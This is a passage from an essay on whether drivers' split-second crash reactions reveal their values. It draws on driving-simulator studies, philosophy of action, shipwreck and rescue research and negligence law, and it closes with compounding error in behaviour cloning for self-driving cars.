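The evidence that the drivers' reflexes overrode their values is weak. The difference is four people and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Four of the 11 chose braking, which nearly all the drivers had tried and which the simulator had made useless. Of the seven who spared the bus while driving, four had not steered at all. Pradhan and colleagues also doubt that the drivers noticed the bus, since the truck may have taken up all their attention, and a driver who never saw the bus could not have chosen to put its passengers at risk.

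Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, used a similar scene with 31 students who could steer but not brake or accelerate. The truck pulled out from behind the bus in half of the trials, and the bus from behind the truck in the other half. The vehicles came into view 4, 5 or 7 seconds ahead, but the rear one always pulled out when it was 2 seconds away. The extra seconds gave the students more time to study the scene, but no more time to respond to the emergency.

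Wang and colleagues coded a response as "utilitarian", meaning that it minimized total harm, if the participant drove off the road, hit a stopped vehicle or headed for the truck. By this standard, 44 percent of responses minimized harm at 4 seconds, 74 percent at 5 seconds and 61 percent at 7 seconds. They conclude that more time to take in the surroundings leads to more harm-minimizing choices, although they did not expect the drop at 7 seconds.

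The order of the trials suggests a different explanation. Every participant met the six scenes in the same order:

| Order | Vehicle that pulls out | Seconds in view | Scored as minimizing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Truck | 4 | 65% |
| 2 | Bus | 5 | 65% |
| 3 | Truck | 5 | 84% |
| 4 | Bus | 7 | 32% |
| 5 | Bus | 4 | 23% |
| 6 | Truck | 7 | 90% |

Over the session, the score rose across the trials where the truck pulled out and fell across those where the bus did. When the truck pulled out, participants counted as minimizing harm if they steered right or kept going straight. When the bus pulled out, Wang and colleagues treated a left turn into the truck as the harm-minimizing choice. The scores would follow this pattern if participants increasingly went right or straight regardless of which vehicle was coming toward them. This explanation is tentative because the paper doesn't make it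 entirely clear how the researchers coded a swerve off the road to the right when the bus pulled out. But time in view explains the bus trials poorly, since the score was highest at 5 seconds and low at both 4 and 7.

Participants did steer right more than twice as often as left. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who drive on the right and see danger ahead and to the left veer right to get away from it. The preference seems to depend on the road. In an experiment by Pradhan and colleagues, also in the US, the road had barriers on the right, and nine drivers steered left while only three went right. Neither of the Osnabrück experiments by Sütfeld's group found a meaningful preference for either lane.

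A program trained to imitate Wang's participants might learn little more than to steer right. It would then steer away from the bus whenever the bus was on the left, which would look like concern for the passengers.

### Why the results differ so much

Other experiments have found that almost everyone minimizes harm. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) tested 189 people in a virtual car moving at 36 km/h. They again had 4 seconds to choose a lane with the arrow keys. One man stood in one lane, and two, four or six stood in the other. Only 7 participants hit the group of two, 12 hit the group of four and 7 hit the group of six.

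Participants also mostly spared younger people over older ones. To check whether they were just reacting to size, the researchers included a kneeling adult as tall as the child. Participants still tended to spare the child, so height alone can't explain the preference.

At the other extreme, Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making Behind the Wheel*, gave 32 drivers in a simulator up to 2 seconds to avoid a group of five pedestrians. According to Pucci and Gagliardi, only 43 percent of drivers avoided the group when one pedestrian was on the other side, and only 62.5 percent did when nobody was there.

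More than a third of the drivers hit five people when they could have hit no one. No plausible set of values would make them want to do that, so they must have failed to see the free path, or to decide or steer in time. Samuel and colleagues found that drivers under time pressure were less likely to glance at the left and right sides of the crosswalk, and Pucci and Gagliardi note that visibility was low. Because so many drivers hit people even when they could have avoided everyone, the 43 percent figure doesn't mean that most drivers would rather hit five people than one. Some of the other 57 percent may not have made a choice at all, although Wang and colleagues, who cite the same result, describe the whole group as having chosen inaction.

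Faulhaber's participants had a much easier task than a surprised driver has. They practiced first, saw the types of avatar before the trials began, and knew they would have to pick one of two lanes. They only had to recognize what was in each lane and press a key if they wanted to switch. A surprised driver has to notice the danger, look for a way out, judge whether it is clear and then steer, and a 2-second limit leaves little time for all of that.

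Time, surprise and the difficulty of the task all vary between these experiments, so we can't say how much each one matters. Wang and colleagues cite another simulator experiment in which 73 percent of drivers minimized harm, which falls between the two extremes. Pucci and Gagliardi report a general tendency toward harm-minimizing choices in virtual reality. I think this tendency describes what people choose when they know their options. It is a much less reliable guide to what they would do if a truck suddenly appeared in their lane.

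### How much a virtual crash can show

In one part of Faulhaber's driving simulator experiment, participants could save a group of people by driving off a cliff. About half were consistently willing to do this even for the smallest number of people, and in the best-fitting model, people reliably sacrificed themselves once they could save five. Participants were in no real danger, which matters a great deal here because it is hard to believe that half of all drivers would give up their lives so readily.

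Participants may also see the situation differently from the researchers. One man drove into the group instead of off the cliff, but explained afterwards that he had meant to stop the car that way. He thought it was moving too slowly to kill anyone and expected injuries at worst. The recorded choice looks like a man sacrificing several people to save himself, but by his own account he expected everyone to survive. A related Osnabrück experiment, described by Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, has the same difficulty. The screen went black before the collision, so participants couldn't be certain whether the people in the road were hurt or killed.

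Other critics object to how the experiments present the choice. Ramirez, as summarized by Pucci and Gagliardi, argues that the keyboard, the warning tone and the lack of any reason for being in the car made the 2017 experiment artificial. Sütfeld and colleagues concede that the missing brakes and the keyboard made it less realistic. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) point out that research has concentrated on life-and-death dilemmas and neglected ordinary decisions such as merging or changing lanes.

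The 2019 experiments provide a partial answer. In one of them, Sütfeld and colleagues had 85 people make similar choices either in a headset with about 4 seconds to respond or on an ordinary screen with no time limit. Each person saw both a realistic road and a plain version that described the obstacles in text. Their choices hardly differed between these conditions. The main exception was that people valued the elderly more highly on the realistic road, perhaps because the elderly figures were hard to tell from younger adults. This difference was clear only in the second experiment. In that experiment, people who played a lot of video games chose much like everyone else.

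This suggests that headsets and keyboards don't distort people's answers much. But it could also mean that choosing a lane in virtual reality with 4 seconds to think is much like filling in a survey. Even with no time limit, people gave between 72 and 82 percent of their answers within the time the headset group had. In every version, participants knew a choice was coming, had exactly two options and faced no danger, so agreement among the versions can't show how people would behave in a real emergency.

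The agreement may not extend far beyond these lane choices either. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment in which people could save five others by pushing a man off a footbridge. Seventy percent pushed him in virtual reality, while 10 percent of those who read about the situation said they would. Cecchini and colleagues asked people to judge drivers in ordinary traffic and found that judgments differed between text and video, with no simple pattern.

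There is better evidence that simulators reproduce the general effects of hurry. *MotoSafety* (2026), a paper on predicting motorcycle collisions, reports that people under time pressure drive faster, change lanes more often and brake harder both in simulators and on real roads, though the size of the effects may differ. These findings don't cover whom a driver would hit, but they make me more willing to believe that haste increases mistakes in real crashes too, though I wouldn't rely on the exact figure of 12 percent.

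A more realistic experiment would surprise every driver and also vary who is in the road, but it would need many more drivers. After one unexpected crash, a driver will be on the lookout for another, which is why Pradhan and colleagues used only one crash per person. To collect 909 choices that way, Sütfeld and colleagues would have needed 909 drivers for each condition.

### From choices to instructions

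Even if the measurements were perfect, cars should not necessarily act on them. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, a commentary with the same title as the paper it criticizes, the philosopher Keeling (2017) argues that what people do in a crash doesn't tell us what a car ought to do. Engineers programming a car can think carefully, unlike people in a crash, so Keeling sees no reason to start from snap decisions when there are well-developed moral theories to draw on.

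Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018), in *Response*, reply that people made similar choices whether they had 1 second or 4 to decide, and that the choices were too consistent, at least with 4 seconds, for critical thinking to have broken down. They add that moral theories conflict and can have unwelcome implications. Under utilitarianism, for instance, a car might have to hit a cyclist who is wearing a helmet instead of one who isn't, because the first is more likely to survive. They also say they never meant for cars to copy human behavior without reflection. Each value in their model is a number that engineers can inspect and change, and engineers can also remove a factor such as age.

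I find that last point the most convincing because it shows an advantage of modeling values over copying behavior. When one lane is blocked and the other is empty, a program that perfectly copied the 1-second choices would hit the obstacle about one time in eight. A program that took its values from the 4-second choices and always spared the more valuable obstacle would take the empty lane.

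## Whether an unreflective act can show what a person values

Taking a car's values from the 4-second choices assumes that people show what they care about more clearly when they have time to think. One of the oldest arguments on the subject leads to the opposite conclusion, that people show this more clearly when they act without deliberating.

### Sudden danger as a test of character

In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that staying calm in sudden danger is a better sign of courage than staying calm in danger a person saw coming. A timid man who has some warning can work out what a brave one would do and force himself to do it, but when danger is sudden he has no time to prepare, so he has to act on the character he already has.

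The argument is that surprise rules out calculation, so the act must come from character. But it could also come from other sources, several of which Aristotle describes in the same chapter, where he lists five conditions that people mistake for courage. One is experience. Professional soldiers look brave because they are well armed and know which dangers are not serious, but they are the first to run when outmatched, while citizen soldiers stay and die. Another is passion, which makes wounded animals charge. Aristotle remarks that if this were courage, hungry donkeys would be brave too, since no beating will drive them from their food. The soldiers' case is roughly like explaining the driver's swerve as habit, and the animals' case is roughly like explaining it as reflex, so surprise alone doesn't rule out either explanation.

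A few chapters earlier, Aristotle says that acts done on the spur of the moment are voluntary but not chosen, and that choices tell us more about character than actions do. This makes it puzzling that he treats an unchosen act as such good evidence of character. He probably does so because he thinks people form their characters by what they repeatedly do, as athletes do by training, so a sudden act reflects years of earlier conduct. This explanation fits a soldier who has faced many dangers better than it fits the driver, who may have looked after children for years but has probably never swerved around one before.

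Aristotle says that nobody throws cargo into the sea for its own sake, but any sensible person will do it in a storm to save the crew. Sailors who do this still value the cargo, but less than their lives. An emergency leaves few options open, so even a sincere act shows only how the person ranks those few.

He also considers how people feel afterwards. Someone who does harm because he didn't know the circumstances acts involuntarily if he is sorry. If he isn't sorry, his act is "not voluntary" instead, because he is a different sort of person. The two acts may look identical, and only the later reaction separates them. If someone had been sitting in the parked car, the driver's horror on finding out would be better evidence of their values than anything in the log.

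### Fast because skilled

Modern philosophers in Aristotle's tradition try to close the gap in his argument by separating skill from habit. McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) contrasts a lioness, who defends her cubs on blind instinct, with a kind person, who acts because the situation calls for kindness. Annas's *Virtue and Heroism* (2016) compares acquiring a virtue to learning to build. Beginners copy others and follow simple rules, but eventually understand the reasons for what they do and can handle jobs nobody has shown them.

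Annas argued in *Practical Expertise* (2012) that expert action is easy to mistake for routine because it is just as direct and effortless. But a skill is "constantly informed by the way the person is thinking", as she puts it in a phrase Adams quotes in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue* (2015), so the difference should show when the situation changes. Unlike a driver following a routine, a skilled driver responds differently to a child than to a cardboard box. The skill view therefore leads back to the test of sensitivity to stakes, and it explains how someone could pass that test without deliberating. However, skill takes practice, and drivers get far less practice with children in the road than builders get at building.

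Annas's account also makes failure in an emergency hard to interpret. She gives the example of the villagers of Le Chambon in France, who hid Jewish refugees during the German occupation and said afterwards that they had only done what anyone should. Annas believes them, and argues that they had ordinary decency and were unusual only in that it held up under threat. If so, someone who is kind in everyday life but fails under threat has shown that their kindness isn't robust, not that it was never there. A good act under pressure would then be stronger evidence that a person holds a value than a bad act would be that they don't.

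Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, makes a related case for gut feelings. Psychologists had traced moral intuitions to automatic, inflexible emotional responses, but Railton points to research suggesting that the emotional system learns flexibly. A driver's flash of alarm at a ball rolling into the road could then reflect long experience of what tends to follow a ball. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* replies that even if an intuition is shown to be learned, philosophers who rely on it still need to give reasons for trusting it.

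Learning can go wrong. Brownstein (2019), in *The Virtues and Vices of Spontaneity*, contrasts the common advice to trust your instincts about a threatening stranger with studies in which Americans associate black faces with crime. In *Architecture of the Implicit Mind*, he describes a police officer who sees a black man make a seemingly furtive movement, tenses up and perhaps reaches for a weapon. The outcome then shapes the officer's later reactions. Brownstein argues that this prejudice has the same underlying structure as a well-trained instinct, so an observer can't tell them apart by speed or fluency.

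Brownstein nevertheless thinks spontaneous acts reflect on the people who do them. In *Implicitness and the Self*, he argues that an act reflects your character when it reflects something you care about, and that you can care about something without knowing it or while judging that you don't. His example is Wesley Autrey, who jumped onto the New York subway tracks to protect a man who had fallen during a seizure. People who do such things often say they just reacted, but on this view the act still reflects their character.

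In a comment on the essay, Shannon Spaulding objects that people care about many things at once, and that which one they act on depends heavily on the situation. It is then hard to tell from an act what matters most to the person. Brownstein admits that he may not be able to solve this, but replies that we don't need to know how someone ranks the things they care about to decide how to treat them. That may be right about praise and blame, but a program that has to choose between a child and a parked car needs the ranking.

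### Standing behind the impulse

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had a stricter standard. Scanlon, in *Reasons and Passions*, credits Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) with renewing interest in when an action or mental state "belongs" to a person. The essay describes an addict who craves a drug but wishes the craving would not move him to act. When he gives in to the craving, Frankfurt says, he is moved by a force other than his own. On Frankfurt's account, a desire is someone's own because of a second-order attitude, meaning a desire about which desires to act on. He calls a creature with no such attitudes a "wanton", and his examples include very young children, as Peeters notes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*.

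Any driver with half a second to react in an emergency is something like a wanton, because there is no time to form an opinion about an impulse before acting on it. An endorsement view therefore has to rely on what the driver thought before or thinks later. This has the practical advantage that the driver can accept part of the act and reject the rest. If asked the next day, the driver might endorse sparing the child but not steering toward a car without checking whether anyone was in it.

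A driver asked the next day knows how things turned out, which can affect the answer. Someone who approves of a swerve that hit an empty car might have condemned the same movement if it had killed a passenger. People also tend to find good reasons for what they have already done. Showing drivers the recording only up to the swerve and asking them before they learn the outcome would help, but this is impossible for drivers who lived through it.

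A deeper objection comes from *Huckleberry Finn*. Huck believes he ought to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, but he lies to protect him and condemns himself for it. On a simple endorsement view, the impulse to protect Jim is not really Huck's, yet most readers think it is the best thing about him. Brownstein's view explains the case better, since Huck plainly cares about Jim. Di Nucci goes further in *Mindlessness*, arguing that people can be free and fully rational when they neither deliberate nor are aware of what they are doing.

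Drivers' endorsement of their actions is probably more useful for ruling out mistakes than for finding values. If drivers consistently reject something they did, that is a strong reason not to copy it. Their failure to endorse an act at the time is very little evidence about whether it reflected their values.

### Habits that store old values

In *Action, Outcome, and Value*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2013) offers a more useful picture than one that treats habit as the opposite of valuing. He draws on research into how animals and machines learn from reward. In his picture, people evaluate actions in two ways. One is to consider the outcomes an action might have in a given situation and weight how good each outcome is by how likely it is.

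$$V(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid s,a)\,U(o)$$

The other doesn't look ahead at all. It attaches a value Q directly to the action in that kind of situation and adjusts it a little after each experience:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

Here r is how well things went this time, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the stored value changes. Looking up a stored value is much faster than thinking through consequences, so people are likely to rely mostly on stored values when they have no time.

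A woman from Paris visits London. At home, cars on her side of the street come from the left, so she has safely looked left before stepping off the curb thousands of times. In London they come from the right, and she steps out in front of a taxi, which barely stops in time. If the stored value of looking left before stepping out had settled at 1, the near miss counts as −10, and α is 0.1, the new value is 1 + 0.1 × (−10 − 1) = −0.1. One near miss is about enough to undo the habit, but she learns this only after stepping in front of the taxi.

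A pedestrian who looks left out of habit before crossing the street does so because she wants to live, or at least because looking left used to help keep her alive. But her habit preserves a movement that once served her without the reason for it, so she repeats the movement even where the reason no longer holds. Rats have likewise kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. A machine that copied her would learn to look left even in London, where traffic comes from the right, but one that knew why she looked left would look right there.

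Cushman and colleagues found signs of such stored verdicts in *Simulating murder* (2012). They asked volunteers to act out violence that they knew was harmless, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer. The volunteers' blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do it or made similar movements with no violent meaning. They seemed to recoil from the act itself, showing an aversion that ordinarily protects people even though nobody could be hurt here.

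The two systems are less separate than they are in the equations. *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (Gershman, Markman and Otto, 2014) found evidence that people can update stored values by mentally replaying events. If so, thinking about an emergency in advance may change how someone reacts to it, so a reflex can be partly shaped by earlier reflection.

### Two sinking ships

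Shipwrecks are one of the few real emergencies in which the time available varies and records show who was on board. Frey, Savage and Torgler (2010), in *Interaction of natural survival instincts and internalized social norms*, compared the Titanic, which took 2 hours and 40 minutes to sink in 1912, with the Lusitania, which sank in 18 minutes after a German submarine torpedoed it in 1915. The two ships and the people aboard them were similar.

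On the Titanic, about three-quarters of the women and a fifth of the men survived, and children also did better than men. On the Lusitania, people between 16 and 35 had the best odds, as one would expect if the fittest had got to the boats first. Frey and colleagues suggest that the impulse to save oneself dominates at first, and that people return to social norms such as "women and children first" if there is time. If they are right, either people reveal their character more when they have time to think, the reverse of what Aristotle claimed, or sudden danger does reveal character and that character is mostly selfish.

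However, survival depends on more than how people act. The Lusitania listed so badly that the crew successfully launched only six of its 48 lifeboats. Many people ended up in cold water, where being young and strong helps regardless of how anyone behaves. The Titanic's officers had time to fill the boats and kept men out of them. The difference in who survived may come from working lifeboats and armed officers rather than from anyone's impulses.

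*Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) covers 18 shipwrecks over three centuries, with more than 15,000 people on board.

| Group | Survived |
|---|---|
| Crew | 61% |
| Captains | 44% |
| Male passengers | 37% |
| Women | 27% |
| Children | 15% |

Women survived at a clearly higher rate than men on only two of the 18 ships, the Titanic and the Birkenhead, a British troopship that sank in 1852. How long a ship took to sink was not linked to women's survival relative to men's. That undercuts the explanation based on time, though 18 ships are too few to rule out a modest effect. Women's relative survival was higher where the captain had ordered priority for women and children, so the Titanic may mostly show what happens when officers enforce a rule.

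Elinder and Erixson sum up their findings as "every man for himself", but their figures have the same limitation as the earlier ones. Men may have survived more often because they pushed past women, or because more of them could swim and none wore long skirts. Even the Lusitania's passengers had over a thousand seconds, far longer than a swerve takes.

### Rescuers who say they didn't think

Some fast acts are plainly unselfish. The Carnegie Hero Fund gives medals to civilians in the US and Canada who risk their lives to save others. For *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, Rand and Epstein (2014) collected published interviews with 51 recipients and had 312 people rate how intuitive or deliberate each decision sounded. The raters judged the recipients' statements overwhelmingly intuitive, about as intuitive as control statements written to describe intuitive decisions. This held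 even when the rescuer would have had time to think.

The sample includes only people who won medals for rescuing others, so it can't show how many people instinctively ran away, or that the first impulse of people in general is to help. The interviews also took place after the rescues, and the expectation that heroes be modest may have shaped the answers. As Annas points out, a rescuer who said "I knew that I was good enough to do it" would sound arrogant and less heroic. Smyth (2018), in *Ich kann nicht anders*, grants first-person reports some privileged status but says that they can't settle how an act came about.

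Smyth also asks why we admire a rescuer who couldn't have done otherwise, since the rescue then seems no more admirable than a lucky bolt of lightning. Smyth answers that such a rescuer embodies values the community shares, as a skilled player embodies a game, and that we admire the person for being like that. If so, the act would be good evidence of the rescuer's values even though the rescuer made no decision. But it gives a program no reason to expect the same values in a randomly chosen driver.

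Experiments on cooperation can include the people who don't help. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) put people in groups of four and gave each a small sum to keep or put into a common pot, which they doubled and shared out equally. People who had to decide within 10 seconds gave more than those who had to wait at least 10 seconds. Their first impulse seemed to be generous, and they seemed to become selfish only when they reflected.

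A replication by 21 laboratories, led by Bouwmeester and Verkoeijen (2017), had a different result. That result depended on how the analysis treated people who were told to hurry but took too long, who made up 65.9 percent of the time-pressure group.

| Difference in giving, hurried minus delayed | Original experiment | 21-laboratory replication |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who kept to the time limits | 15.3 points | 10.4 points |
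| Everyone | 8.6 points | −0.4 points |

Dropping the slow people breaks the random assignment. If people who are confused by the game answer slowly and also give less, the remaining fast group will look generous even if hurrying had no effect on anyone. The bottom row avoids this problem, and the effect vanished there. But it can't rule out an effect on people who do hurry, since most of the group didn't.

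Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, got far more people to respond within the time limits and found more giving under time pressure. Kvarven and colleagues (2020) combined the available experiments in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* and found a small average effect, which came mostly from studies in which participants were told to rely on their emotions.

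So haste probably changes average generosity little, if at all. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to learn values from fast choices, and it agrees with the simulator experiments in which people kept their broad priorities under a 1-second limit. But nobody in these games was afraid, and an average can stay the same even if individuals change in opposite directions.

### How common panic is

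Sociologists who study disasters have argued since the 1950s that panic is rare. Clarke (2002), in *Panic: Myth or Reality?*, summarizes decades of this research and concludes that people in disasters usually follow ordinary social rules and often help strangers. This matters because emergency behavior would be nearly worthless as evidence of what people value if panic were the normal response to danger.

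A typical case is the crush at a concert by The Who in Cincinnati in 1979, which killed 11 people. Newspapers described a selfish stampede, but *Panic at "The Who Concert Stampede"* (Johnson, 1987) examined statements to the police and found that people in the crush had mostly tried to help each other, while those pushing from behind didn't know that anyone had fallen. *The Nature of Collective Resilience* (Drury, Cocking and Reicher, 2009) likewise found that mutual help was common and selfish behavior rare in accounts from over 90 survivors and 56 witnesses of the 2005 London bombings. Survivors may have kept quiet about their own bad behavior, but witnesses had less reason to hide it.

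This research is mostly about selfish or frantic flight, but people can also choose badly while remaining considerate. Some of those who escaped from the World Trade Center in 2001 first shut down their computers or collected their things. They were orderly and polite, but the delay was dangerous. The evidence on crowds therefore shows that selfish or frantic flight is uncommon, but not how much emergencies impair people's judgment.

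Pilots provide better evidence on that, because an emergency in flight usually has a known correct response and the pilot's own life is at stake too. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up and mostly kept it up while the aircraft stalled, although recovering from a stall requires pushing the nose down. All 228 people on board died, but nobody would infer from the pilot's recorded control inputs that he wanted to crash.

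In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman and colleagues had 20 airline pilots recover from a simulated stall, once when they expected it and once when they didn't. More of them departed from the correct procedure when the stall was a surprise. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), the same researchers gave 10 pilots predictable training on control failures and another 10 unpredictable, varied training on the same failures. The pilots with varied training took longer to identify the failures during practice but did better in a surprise test afterwards.

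All 20 pilots presumably wanted to land safely, so the difference in what they did came from their training, not their values. The groups were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result fits the skill view because varied practice seems to produce something more adaptable than a routine. It also fits Brownstein's point in *An Ethics of Spontaneity* that people often can't stop to consider which of their impulses to trust when events move fast, which means any improvement has to come beforehand.

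### What the law excuses

Courts must judge emergency acts without knowing for certain what produced them, and they make allowances. In *Brown v. United States* (1921), a self-defense case, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Detached reflection cannot be demanded in the presence of an uplifted knife."

American negligence law has a similar idea, the sudden emergency doctrine. Courts applying it compare a person who faces unexpected danger with a reasonable person in the same emergency, not with one who has time to think. In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation* (1941), an armed robber jumped into a New York taxi and ordered the driver to go. The driver braked hard and leapt out, and the empty cab rolled onto the sidewalk and injured a mother and her two children. The court held that he had not been negligent. The doctrine doesn't protect people who caused the emergency. Some states have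 dropped it as a separate jury instruction, as Colorado did in *Bedor v. Johnson* (2013), because the ordinary standard of reasonable care already accounts for the circumstances.

A court can excuse an act without endorsing it. The New York court excused a taxi driver who had jumped out of his moving cab, but it didn't say that taxi drivers should do this. Aristotle makes the same distinction when he says that some acts done under more pressure than human nature can bear earn pardon but not praise. The law's leniency is therefore no reason to use such acts as examples for other people or machines.

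Germany's ethics commission on automated driving relied on this distinction in the 20 rules it published in 2017. Under Rule 8, a human driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully, but not necessarily culpably. A court makes that judgment afterwards from the particular circumstances, and the commission concluded that programmers can't turn it into a general instruction in advance. Rule 9 forbids cars to distinguish between potential victims by age, sex or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The rules would therefore bar cars from copying the preference for sparing children that people showed in the simulators, even if people hold that preference sincerely.

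### A reflex decided in advance

The commission's reasoning depends on a difference in timing that several writers on self-driving cars had already noted. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) describes a driver who is startled by a small animal, swerves into oncoming traffic and kills a family. Prosecutors probably wouldn't charge the driver, since a forced, split-second reaction involves no forethought or malice. A programmer who gives a car the same response can't use that defense, because programmers work without urgent time pressure and so lack what Lin calls "the sanctuary of reasonable instincts".

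Lin's most uncomfortable example involves a car that has stopped to let children cross the road. It detects a pickup truck about to hit it from behind and dodges to the right. That would normally be sensible, but here the truck hits the children instead. A person who did this might be forgiven, but Lin argues that a court could see premeditated homicide if the car's programmer foresaw the situation, and gross negligence if not. The second charge seems too strong as a general rule, since even careful people can't foresee every situation on the road, but his main point doesn't depend on it.

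Nyholm and Smids (2016) similarly argue in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* that a self-driving car only carries out a choice that groups of people made earlier, even though it may seem to choose in a split second. Those people chose at the planning stage, when they could consider many possible situations together. Nyholm and Smids conclude that the trolley problem, with its lone bystander who has to act at once, is a better model for a human driver than for a self-driving car.

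Goodall (2016), in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, discusses a car that drives a little closer to a small car on one side to keep away from a truck on the other. One driver's habit of doing this hardly matters, but if every automated car does it, people in small cars face more risk everywhere. A reflex would spread in the same way, so cars with a tendency to veer right would have it on every road they use. Goodall also notes that courts don't ask why a panicking human driver did one thing rather than another, but that it is fair to ask this about a programmed car.

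Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, agrees that the grounds for leniency disappear but thinks the car should usually just brake in a straight line. If an obstacle is already within stopping distance, only a sharp swerve will avoid it, and a sharp swerve risks losing control of the car. The car would also need to know a great deal about its surroundings to be sure that the other path was better. Davnall limits the argument to situations with a single vehicle, which excludes the close tailgater, one of Lin's reasons for doubting that braking is always safest. Within that limit the argument is strong, and it applies directly to the child in the residential street. A designer who accepted it would have the car brake, even if every driver in the training data had swerved.

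Lin, Goodall, and Nyholm and Smids were mostly thinking of engineers who write down what a car should do. With behavior cloning, nobody writes down the swerve, and the developers may not know that the program has learned it, so "premeditated" describes the result poorly. But the developers still don't have the driver's excuse, because they chose the recordings and had months to test how the car responded to a cardboard box in its path.

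## How copying errors grow, and why rare emergencies make it worse

If a developer puts a cardboard box in the path of a cloned driving program, the program may do something that no driver in the recordings did, such as steering halfway around the box and then straightening up too early. It may have copied the drivers almost perfectly until one small error put it in a position on the road that none of them had been in.

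*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) illustrates compounding error with a racing game. A person drove around a course while the computer saved screen images and steering angles, and a program learned to predict the angle from the image. It did about as well on new images as on the ones it had trained on, so it had not just memorized them. But when it drove, it failed three or four times per lap, and more recordings didn't fix this. Each small steering error moved the car away from the center of the road, to positions where the screen looked different from nearly everything in the training data. That made another error more likely, and the car often ended up off the road.

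### How one mistake can spoil a trip

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the damage can grow with the square of a task's length. Suppose a trip has T steps, and each step gets a score from 0, if all is well, to 1, if things could not be worse. In the situations that human drivers get into, the program disagrees with the human at step t with probability ε_t, and ε is the average of these probabilities over the trip.

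Until its first mistake, the program has done exactly what the human would have done, so it is still in a situation the human could have reached. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t. After that the program may be in unfamiliar territory, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. There are T − t + 1 of these steps, counting step t itself, which is never more than T. The expected extra cost is then at most

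$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

If J(π*) is the human's expected cost for the trip and J(π̂) is the program's, this gives

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a trip would contain 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 bad steps on average if each mistake affected only one step. The bound allows up to 100² × 0.001 = 10, a hundred times as many.

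Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems are this bad. Suppose the program gets the first step wrong on one trip in ten and would make no other mistakes in familiar situations. Its average error rate in those situations, over 100 steps, is only 0.001. But if the first mistake puts the car in a ditch, one trip in ten has 100 bad steps, an average of 10 per trip. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the trip, the average would be about 5, because fewer bad steps follow a later mistake.

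Most mistakes are easier to recover from than driving into a ditch. Bagnell suggests treating T as how long one mistake can keep causing trouble, which may be much shorter than the trip. A car that drifts slightly in its lane may be back in the center two seconds later, but the harm from hitting a child can't be undone.

### Asking the driver again

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The program first trains on ordinary demonstrations. Then it drives, and at each step the human expert gives the action they would have taken, which the program records but does not carry out. The developers add these answers to the data, retrain the program and let it drive again. If the program tends to drift toward the edge of the road, the data soon include the expert's actions for getting back. In Bagnell's racing game, DAgger reduced failures to nearly zero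 per lap with the same number of human examples.

The improvement depends on how easily the expert can recover. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε now measures mistakes in the situations the program itself gets into. If u is equivalent to three bad steps, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.3. If nobody can recover from the mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again. So the guarantee is weakest for the mistakes that matter most in an emergency, such as a swerve into a wall.

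*Imitation Learning* notes that DAgger also assumes the expert is available on demand. This is hard to arrange in the middle of a crash. The program has to get into the emergency by itself, which is too dangerous on a real road. In a simulator, the expert would have to keep steering a car that ignores them, although people normally steer by watching how the car responds. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, a 2026 paper on robot control, uses a variant called HG-DAgger, in which the human takes over when the program seems to be going wrong. But a human who has to take over within half a second is also reacting to an emergency, so all the same problems apply.

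The alternative is to freeze the simulation and let the expert think. This would probably produce much better advice, but the data would no longer show how people act in emergencies. That shouldn't matter to a developer who only wants a safe car, but it is a problem for anyone hoping to learn from human reflexes, because DAgger works best in emergencies when it replaces those reflexes with considered judgments.

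### When the length of the trip stops mattering

The quadratic bound assumes a given error rate and doesn't cover how many recordings it takes to reach that rate. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) addresses this question. According to the summary of its result in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), a longer task need not make imitation any worse if training uses the logarithmic loss, the usual objective for behavior cloning.

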